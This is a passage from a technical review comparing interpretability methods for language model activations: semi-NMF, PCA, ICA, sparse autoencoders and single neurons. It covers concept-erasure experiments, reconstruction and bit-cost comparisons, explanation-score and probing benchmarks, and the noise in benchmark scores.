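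The children of one parent shared almost no top tokens, so the parent was not just covering the same ten tokens several times. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are part of the MLP, not artifacts of the factorization.

The control is too weak to establish this. Semi-NMF chooses parents whose combinations reconstruct the children, so a parent usually points in a direction similar to its children's and should promote some of the same tokens even if the grouping is arbitrary. The control uses random components with no such connection to the parent, so it would show a gap whether or not the grouping is arbitrary. A better control would average random groups of components and measure how well each average covers its own members. The weekday experiment is stronger evidence because it amplifies the shared and exclusive neurons separately.

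### Erasing knowledge

Researchers have also used matrix factorization to make models forget concepts. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to erase 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II. One of their methods fits semi-NMF to MLP activations and removes the concept's components from the MLP weights. Another, EMBER, edits the token embeddings.

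EMBER collects the tokens that appear in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and factors their embeddings into components. This is not semi-NMF, because the codes can have either sign. The sparsity rule also applies to the codes, so each component keeps only the 1% of tokens on which it is strongest. A component counts as related to the concept if its codes are much larger on tokens found only in the concept sentences than on tokens found only in the neutral ones, and if a language model agrees that its tokens fit. EMBER then subtracts these components from the embedding of each affected concept token t:

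eₜ ← eₜ − δ(Y₁ₜz₁ + Y₂ₜz₂ + …)

The sum covers only the components related to the concept. With δ = 1, the edit removes exactly their contribution, but larger values often worked better.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. A good method lowers accuracy on the concept but preserves accuracy on related topics, such as other fantasy novels. For comparison, CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress SAE latents, and RMU fine-tunes it to turn its activations on the concept into random vectors.

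| Method | Gemma, concept | Gemma, related | Llama, concept | Llama, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| EMBER | 49.4% | 86.4% | 45.8% | 85.4% |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| Semi-NMF and EMBER | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 29.2% | 82.0% | 26.9% | 79.2% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |
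| RMU and EMBER | 29.9% | 80.8% | 22.2% | 81.6% |

On its own, semi-NMF erased less than the SAE-based CRISP in both models and did slightly more damage to related topics, so its lead in the steering test did not carry over to this task. This does not show that SAE latents are better directions, because the two methods also edit the model in different ways.

The combination of semi-NMF and EMBER did better when Suslik and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the edited models on a few paragraphs about the concept. Llama's accuracy rose to only 35%, compared with 70% after RMU and 76% after CRISP. Adding EMBER to those two methods lowered these to 47% and 52%. In Gemma, semi-NMF with EMBER also regained only about 6 points, but CRISP with EMBER ended slightly lower, at 42%.

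EMBER's choice of direction matters. Adding random noise of a similar size to the same tokens left Llama's accuracy on the concept at 76.9%, compared with 45.8% with EMBER. The edits affected at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma, it could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

Resistance to fine-tuning is better evidence of erasure than low accuracy immediately after an edit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. EMBER's edit could also be reversed in models like Gemma, where the output matrix starts as a copy of the embeddings. EMBER leaves that matrix unchanged, so an attacker could use it to restore the original embeddings.

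### The case for single neurons

Semi-NMF groups neurons partly because single neurons seem hard to interpret. Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on them too early.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average values. If the right verb's logit is normally 4 higher than the wrong verb's, and 3.6 higher with only the selected neurons, the selection is 90% faithful, assuming that the gap is zero when every neuron is at its average.

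About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which is about as sparse as a selection of SAE latents. This required a better method of estimating each neuron's effect. With the older method, selections of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times as large as selections of MLP activations. A likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special status that output coordinates lack. This supports fitting semi-NMF to the activations.

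The same study traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them by hand into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Arora and colleagues say such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and researchers need better ways to cluster them. Semi-NMF is one candidate because it groups neurons automatically.

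*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

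Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and others have criticized it. *Media Monitor* cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports part of the argument with measurements. In a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected sub-networks raised the loss by just 2.9%.

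In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Even if every neuron is readable, there are more of them to read per token in larger models, which makes grouping them more useful.

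Neurons also look simpler when we study their outputs instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both the neuron promotes the token "John", which is part of the answer. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

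They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. This fits the weekday experiment, where several groups of neurons together determine which day the model names.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) are less optimistic about single neurons. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. It does this by maximizing kurtosis across the vocabulary, much as ICA can maximize it across activations. To test a direction, they had a language model describe it and write sentences to match. These sentences activated the neuron more strongly than neutral ones in 46–71% of cases, depending on the layer. Using SAE latents to split up the neuron instead gave at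 most 49%.

This does not directly contradict the 1% figure. ROTATE searches each weight vector 50 times, so it will return many directions for any neuron, and some may be closely related in meaning.

For semi-NMF, the more important question is whether a group of neurons does anything its highest-weighted neuron can't do alone. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Shafran and colleagues did not include single neurons in their steering test. Repeating the test with only the highest-weighted neuron from each of the 100 components would show how much the other neurons contribute to steering.

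## Comparing reconstruction: rank, sparsity and what is left over

Which method reconstructs activations better depends on what is held fixed. PCA does better for a given number of dictionary directions, but SAEs can do better for a given number of nonzero coefficients per token or a given amount of storage per token.

### Equal rank and equal sparsity

If every token has to use the same k directions, no choice of directions gives a lower total squared error on the centred data than PCA's (the Eckart-Young theorem). The remaining error is the sum of the eigenvalues that PCA leaves out. With only k directions, ICA, semi-NMF and SAEs can therefore at best tie with PCA, apart from differences in how they treat the mean. ICA does tie, because FastICA first keeps the k leading principal components and then only changes the axes within that subspace. With all d components, PCA and ICA both reconstruct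 the activations exactly, but they use about d coefficients per token.

An SAE can reconstruct activations better than PCA with the same number of coefficients per token because it can use different directions for different tokens. Suppose there are 100 features with perpendicular directions, and each activation is one of them, chosen equally often, with a strength of +1 or −1. All 100 directions have the same variance, so ten principal components explain only 10% of the total. A dictionary of the 100 features reconstructs every activation exactly with one coefficient per token, but the code must also record which feature it belongs to.

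### The cost in bits

Both kinds of code can be compared by counting bits. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, which take 36,864 bits at 16 bits each. One hundred PCA scores take 1,600 bits, and each token needs no further bits because the components are the same for every token.

The values of 100 active SAE latents also take 1,600 bits. Identifying which of the 16,384 latents are active takes about 875 more. Listing their indices separately would take 14 bits each, or 1,400 in total, but their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(100!), or about 525 bits.

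| Code for one activation | Values | Names | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 PCA or ICA scores | 36,864 | 0 | 36,864 |
| 100 PCA scores | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 100 of 16,384 latents | 1,600 | 875 | 2,475 |
| 100 of 65,536 latents | 1,600 | 1,075 | 2,675 |

An SAE with 100 active latents out of 16,384 should be compared with PCA at about 154 components rather than 100, because the SAE's code must also record which latents are active. The exact number depends on the precision of the stored values. At 8 bits per value, identifying the active latents takes more bits than storing their values.

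The dictionary also has to be stored once. One hundred PCA directions take 3.7 million bits (about half a megabyte), and 16,384 SAE decoder directions take 604 million bits (about 75 megabytes). Over a billion tokens, the SAE's dictionary adds less than one bit per token. For fewer than about 17,600 tokens, the original activations would take less space than the SAE's dictionary and codes.

Bits measure compression, but L0 remains more useful for interpretability because someone inspecting a token has to look at 100 coefficients in either case.

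### PCA and SAEs on language models

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) fits a PCA baseline on 200 million activations and treats every component as a latent. The encoder is the PCA matrix, the decoder is its transpose, and the constant is the mean activation. Reconstruction is perfect, but L0 is close to the model's width.

The PCA baseline was compared with more than 200 SAEs, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. For the largest dictionaries, that L0 range corresponds to about 580 to 23,500 bits per token. The baseline keeps all its components, so it doesn't show how well PCA would perform with the same number of bits as an SAE.

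Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best. It works like TopK but fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each token. TopK came second, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty came last. Most of the differences shrank as L0 rose from 100 to 500. Larger dictionaries generally preserved predictions better.

Delisle and Tan gave PCA and SAEs 64 coefficients per token. They measured only the variance outside the first principal component, because massive activations inflate the usual figure. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

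unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, where w is 97%, SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but missed about 14% of the variance outside that 97%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside w.

By this stricter measure, SAEs beat both PCA with 64 fixed components and an adaptive version that could choose different components for each token, but they still left 12–33% of the variance unexplained. The budgets were also not quite equal. GPT-2's SAE had 3,072 latents, and specifying which 64 were used takes about 445 bits, enough to store another 28 PCA scores.

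A method between PCA and SAEs can also reconstruct activations well. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted 16 principal components in each. This explained 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for a single PCA with 256 components. The clustered method uses 264 bits per token, including 8 to identify the cluster, while the single PCA uses 4,096.

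In *stefanhex's shortform*, a page of short research notes, clustering alone explained 72–87% of the variance in Pythia-70M activations, while SAEs often explained more than 90%. The method replaced each activation with the center of its cluster, using about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters. With 16,384 clusters, identifying the center takes only 14 bits per activation.

For Gaussian data spread evenly over Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, 14 bits could explain at most 4% of the variance. The activations are therefore far from evenly spread, but this does not show that they consist of sparse features. They may fall into natural groups, or a few directions may hold most of the variance. Testing random data with the same covariance would help distinguish these explanations. stefanhex tentatively reported 70–85% for random data, but had not checked the code.

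### PCA, semi-NMF and SAEs on image models

*DUNE* compares all three methods on the same activations, although they come from image models. The models are DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, and a vision transformer trained on labeled ones. Both have a width of 768. PCA kept 192 components, and the other methods had 6,144 directions, eight times the width. Most SAEs had a target of 20 active latents per token.

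The table shows the variance each method explained and how accurately the model classified images when it used the reconstructions. JumpReLU SAEs set a code to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

| Method | DINOv2, variance | DINOv2, accuracy | Labeled, variance | Labeled, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 100% | 84.3% | 100% | 85.1% |
| PCA | 84.2% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
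| Semi-NMF | 57.2% | 78.3% | 66.9% | 84.9% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 47.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| TopK SAE | 88.6% | 82.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 99.97% | 84.3% | 99.99% | 85.1% |

The TopK SAE explained more variance than PCA in both models. At 16 bits per value, it also needs only about 511 bits per token, compared with 3,072 for PCA. Together, these results are good evidence that the activations have sparse structure that PCA can't exploit.

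Semi-NMF did poorly, and the likely causes are the L1 penalty on the codes, the optimization and the smaller training set, which had 400,000 tokens compared with about 2.6 million for the SAEs. The sign constraint cannot be the reason, since 769 suitable directions would be enough for an exact reconstruction even with that constraint.

Semi-NMF found coherent directions despite its poor reconstruction. Three vision-language models compared the images that most activated each method's directions, and on DINOv2 they preferred the images from semi-NMF to those from every other method. On the labeled model, however, semi-NMF ranked eighth of 12.

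The JumpReLU result is probably misleading. These SAEs control sparsity through a penalty, so they can miss the target of 20 active latents. The study does not report the L0 they reached, but their reconstruction was near-perfect and their directions were the least coherent of any method, which suggests that the codes were dense.

The study's own method, also called DUNE, divides each neuron's incoming weights among several subunits whose values add up to the original neuron's value. Reconstruction is therefore exact, but as with full PCA, the codes are not sparse.

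### Why variance and predictions disagree

Variance explained doesn't depend on which directions the model uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers read only the second. A reconstruction that keeps only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but discards everything the later layers read. A reconstruction that halves the first coordinate and keeps the second explains only about 75% of the variance but doesn't change the model's predictions.

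This disagreement is mild in the labeled image model, where variance explained ranged from 67% to almost 100% while accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points. It is clearer in *DUNE*'s language-model tests, which leave out PCA and semi-NMF. The table shows results for MLP outputs at layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M. A lower KL divergence means the reconstruction changes the model's predictions less.

| Method | Variance explained | KL divergence |
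|---|---|---|
| Public transcoder | 67.5% | 0.060 |
| Public JumpReLU SAE | 87.7% | 0.083 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 94.3% | 0.096 |
| Archetypal SAE | 94.7% | 0.113 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 95.9% | 0.073 |

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the output from that same output. Of the methods in the table, the transcoder explained the least variance but changed the language model's predictions least. The methods also differ in training data and L0, so the table does not show which is best.

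SAEBench's loss recovered score measures predictions directly, but it can also look better than it should:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.6 and 10, the score is 98.7%. Setting an entire layer to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Yet a rise of 0.1 in the loss means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average.

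### What SAEs leave unexplained

When an SAE has no latent for a feature, that feature stays in the reconstruction error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the London boroughs. An SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error might have this cause. The error is e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the reconstruction. A missing feature contributes to e along a fixed direction, so a linear map should predict part of e from x. They fitted such a map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

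The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A separate linear readout predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Shrinkage could explain some of this, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. It doesn't explain all of it, because shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

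Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the linear map can't predict. In the middle layers, this part stayed roughly constant as SAEs with a similar L0 became wider, so a larger dictionary reduced only the linear part. If this continues, widening SAEs will never be enough to reconstruct these activations completely.

PCA has no nonlinear error by this definition, because the components it drops are a linear function of the activation x. An SAE's nonlinear error is the part of its reconstruction that is not a linear function of x, with the sign reversed, so it could come from the encoder's thresholds. To check this, the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower search for better codes. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, which suggests that the dictionary or the limit on active latents matters more.

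They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs. Delisle and Tan tried a one-dimensional version. They removed the first principal component from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the component back to the SAE's output. This method requires one extra coefficient per token. It reduced the error outside that component by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% of the variance to about 22%, but by only 1–5% in the other models tested. PCA and SAEs can therefore complement each other, at least where one direction dominates.

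### What fitting costs

The methods differ in how much data they need and in what they must hold in memory.

| Method | Examples of data used | Held in memory during fitting |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 200 million activations in SAEBench | A d × d covariance matrix |
| ICA | 1 million activations per layer in ICA Lens | All activations, in the current ICA Lens software |
| Semi-NMF | 400,000 tokens in *DUNE* | The codes of every token |
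| SAE | 2.6 million tokens in *DUNE*, 500 million in SAEBench, 4–16 billion in Gemma Scope | Weights and a small batch |

PCA can process any amount of data in batches, because the covariance matrix stays the same size. For ICA, a million activations of width 2,304 take about 9 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Semi-NMF's codes for 400,000 tokens and 6,144 directions take about 10 gigabytes. The codes would take about 33 terabytes for 16,384 directions and the 500 million tokens used to train an SAEBench SAE.

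SAEs avoid this memory problem but need more computation and tuning. *DUNE* tested 99 SAE configurations for each combination of image model and dictionary size, while PCA required choosing only the number of components. Some SAEs need only part of a full training run. In SAEBench, many scores were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. Training Gemma Scope took a great deal of compute, but anyone can now download the whole collection. Training compute therefore matters most for models that have no public SAEs.

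Once fitted, most of the methods add little processing time. In *DUNE*'s timings, DINOv2 took 374 milliseconds to process a batch of images, 377 with PCA and 408–418 with most SAEs. It took 1,083 with matching pursuit, which picks latents one after another. The semi-NMF time is not comparable because it excludes the search for each new image's codes.

### Recognizing a misleading comparison

A reconstruction score reported without L0 is a warning sign, as the JumpReLU result shows. A high score is also a warning sign if a trivial method nearly matches it. In GPT-2, for example, the SAEs score 99.6%, but one principal component alone explains 97%.

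Studies also define variance explained differently. stefanhex first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, as much as SAEs with an L0 above 100. The figure fell after readers pointed out that the SAE scores used a different definition. The choice of mean can also matter. Suppose two coordinates average 10 and −10, each with a variance of 1. Always predicting these averages explains 0% of the variance if the baseline is each coordinate's own mean, but 99% if it is the overall mean of zero. *DUNE*'s formula appears to use an overall mean, so its percentages may be higher than those of other studies.

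The choice of tokens can also change the result. Karvonen and colleagues exclude special tokens, and Engels and colleagues use only tokens after position 200 because earlier ones are easier to reconstruct. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same SAE.

Two SAEs can also reconstruct equally well with different latents. To rebuild (10, 0), one SAE can use a single latent along (1, 0) with a code of 10. Another can use two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a code of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training doesn't favor the single latent unless the other active latent is needed for something else.

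Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs build the dominant first component from a different set of latents in each training run. Of the 50 GPT-2 latents whose removal most hurt the model's predictions, only 6.4% had a match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty favors one latent with a code of 10 over two whose codes sum to 16.7, because it penalizes the sum. With the penalty, 94.9% of the top 50 had a match, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

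## Comparing interpretability: explanation scores, probes and patching

An accurate code is no use for interpretation if nobody can tell what its parts represent. Cunningham and colleagues compared how interpretable each method's directions were by giving each direction an automated explanation score, which OpenAI researchers had devised for single neurons.

1. Measure the direction's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
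2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show GPT-4 five of them with the value for each token, and ask it when the direction is active.
3. Give this explanation to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five from the top 20 and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions follow the activations perfectly, and 0 means the explanation doesn't help predict them. One SAE latent explained as words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and another explained as legal terms scored 0.19. A low score can also come from a poor explanation. In an early test, a latent explained as the dollar sign scored 0.38, probably because it also responded to pound and euro signs.

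### SAEs against PCA, ICA and random directions

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions per method at each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. They compared SAE latents with principal components, ICA components, the original coordinates and random directions. The SAEs had twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

In the early layers, the SAE latents scored much higher than the alternatives. ICA was the best of these and matched the SAE at layer 4. In the last of the six layers, the SAE had little advantage over any of them.

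SAEs may work less well in later layers, but the explanation score could also understate how interpretable their latents are. One latent in the last layer makes a closing parenthesis more likely as the next token. GPT-4 saw only the text that activated each latent, not the latent's effect on the output, so it could easily miss what such a latent does.

PCA and ICA can find at most d features, where d is the number of activation dimensions. This limit can't explain why they scored lower per direction, because SAEs with fewer than d latents scored about as well as larger ones.

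The SAE's lead might also come from the threshold that keeps its latents at zero on most tokens. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the K largest PCA or ICA codes for each activation, with K equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This explained at most a small part of the lead.

### What the averages hide

An average interpretability score over 150 principal components can hide large differences among them. In earlier tests on a 2,048-neuron MLP layer of Pythia-70M, roughly the first 30 components were highly interpretable, but later ones were no easier to explain than single neurons. If a study scores the first 150 components, those 30 make up a fifth of the sample but only 1.5% of all components. The average then overstates how interpretable a typical component is and understates how interpretable the leading ones are.

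Thresholds had a mixed effect in the same tests. Without their thresholds, the SAE's directions still scored higher than neurons on the usual mix of top and random fragments, but their explanations were nearly useless for predicting activations on random fragments alone. Adding thresholds to neurons and random directions hardly changed their scores on the mix. A threshold removes noise, but it also makes the random fragments harder to tell apart from the top ones, because the protocol only uses random fragments in which the direction is active somewhere, and with a threshold these are more like the top fragments.

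Mixing top and random fragments can also give a high score to an explanation that captures none of the variation within a fragment. Suppose a direction has activations of 7, 9, 7 and 9 in a fragment full of numbers, and 0, 2, 0 and 2 in an ordinary fragment. An explanation such as "numeric text" might lead to predictions of 8 throughout the first fragment and 1 throughout the second. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.96, even though the predictions are constant within each fragment.

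At layer 2 of the residual stream, SAE latents did no better than the original coordinates on the score that mixes top-activating and random fragments. Some of those coordinates stayed high through whole passages of numbers. The SAE latents did better on both types of fragment when each was scored separately.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparison using only random fragments. All the scores fell sharply, but the SAE latents stayed ahead, most clearly in the early layers. However, ten random fragments contain only 640 tokens, so a rare latent may never be strongly active in them.

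### How good was the ICA fit?

Cunningham and colleagues fitted PCA on as much data as the SAEs, but they fitted ICA on only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly. That was probably enough, since Liu and Han later used a million per layer on wider models.

Convergence is a more likely problem. The 2023 comparison used FastICA from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, without the repairs in ICA Lens.

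A better fit might have raised ICA's scores, but Liu and Han did not compute explanation scores for their fit. ICA's tie at layer 4 is probably a lower limit on its performance there. It is unknown how much of the gap in the early layers would remain with a better fit.

### Patching names into a sentence

Explanation scores concern when a direction is active, whereas patching tests whether changing its activation changes the model's output. For patching, Cunningham and colleagues used prompts such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They made a second version of each prompt by replacing Bob with another name, such as Vanessa.

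They ran Pythia-410M on both versions and saved the codes at one layer. They then ran the original sentence again and moved a chosen set of latents to their values from the second version:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) dⱼ

Here dⱼ is latent j's direction, and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are its codes in the original and second versions. The edit applies at every token. The fewer latents we need to edit to make the model's predictions match those for the second version, the more precisely the method has located the name.

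They chose the latents by running an existing search algorithm on 50 sentences, separately for PCA and for each SAE. The algorithm ranks latents so that changing each additional one usually brings the predictions closer to the target.

At layer 11 of 24, the SAEs needed fewer changes than PCA to get equally close, and the changes were smaller in total. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. Sparse directions might help because a single one can match the difference between the two activations. For example, if the activations differ by 5·(0.6, 0.8), a dictionary containing (0.6, 0.8) needs one change, but PCA with axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two.

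PCA does better if the goal is a complete match, because changing all its components turns the first activation into the second exactly. An SAE changes only the part it can reconstruct, so some difference remains even if one changes every latent. In the experiment, the remaining difference was larger for SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty.

The patching test covers one narrow task and leaves out ICA, but it is better evidence for SAEs over PCA than the explanation scores because it doesn't depend on a language model's ability to describe a pattern.

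### PCA in SAEBench

SAEBench uses a simpler explanation test. GPT-4o mini describes a latent and then judges which of 14 passages activate it. Four of them do, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the judge's accuracy, so always answering "no" would score about 71% on a rarely active latent.

On this test, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above principal components, MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates. But SAEs they trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights scored only slightly below SAEs trained on the real model. Many latents can therefore be easy to explain even when the model has learned nothing. A transformer with random weights still gives different tokens different vectors, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to explain.

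Sparse probing separated the two models much better. SAEs trained on the random model did about as well as single coordinates, or worse. The test has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a text's language, a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, with 4,000 training texts each.

Probes on latents from every SAE clearly beat probes on the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which were 65% accurate in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as the number of latents or components rose from one to five. Karvonen and colleagues plot PCA's scores but don't list them, so the exact margin is hard to state.

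They suggest that SAEs are especially good at capturing concepts that take several latents to express. SAEs may also benefit from having more features to choose from, since PCA offers 2,304 components and the largest of these SAEs has about 65,000 latents. PCA's signed codes are another disadvantage unless one splits them, as Liu and Han did.

### Do SAE probes beat probes on raw activations?

Sparse probing limits every method to the same small number of features, but someone who only wants an accurate classifier can use the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs help build accurate classifiers.

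An SAE computes its codes from the activation, so the codes cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make a concept easier to learn, particularly from few or unreliable examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, using Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. The datasets covered subjects such as front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and athletes' sports.

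The SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to 16 or 128 selected latents. The alternatives were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a version of it that first reduces the activations with PCA. The metric was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

When many methods and settings are compared on test data, one will often win by luck. One study therefore used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

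SAE probes did not improve average performance with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They also showed no benefit in a direct comparison with logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

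An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce one:

| SAE probe | Best alternative | Datasets won by SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Best of both | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

SAE latents helped reveal problems in two datasets. One latent separated human from AI-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Another latent exposed wrong labels in a widely used grammar dataset. In both cases, looking at where an ordinary logistic regression was most active or disagreed with the labels could reveal the same problem.

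These results weaken the case for using SAEs when someone already has labels for the property they want to detect. They are compatible with SAEBench, because an SAE can represent a concept in fewer numbers than PCA and still perform worse than a classifier that uses the whole activation. They don't show that PCA beats SAEs, because PCA regression was only one of the five alternatives.

### SAEs with random parts

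A benchmark for learned features should give a low score to features that were not learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept close to their random initial values. They froze the decoder directions in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

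The main experiments used the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. The partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on every test:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The warning about the tests is right, but the SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it and still satisfy the 0.8 limit on similarity to its starting direction. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should be active. Explanation scores and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, so they can't detect that the decoder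 directions are random.

The frozen encoder is therefore harder for defenders of the explanation score to account for, because its latents respond along directions that were not learned. Random directions scored well below SAE latents in the 2023 comparison, but they had no trained thresholds and the test was different.

### The 2026 audit

The tests can also be noisy. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures, first running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two single runs must differ by about 3.9s for 95% confidence that the difference is real.

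| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

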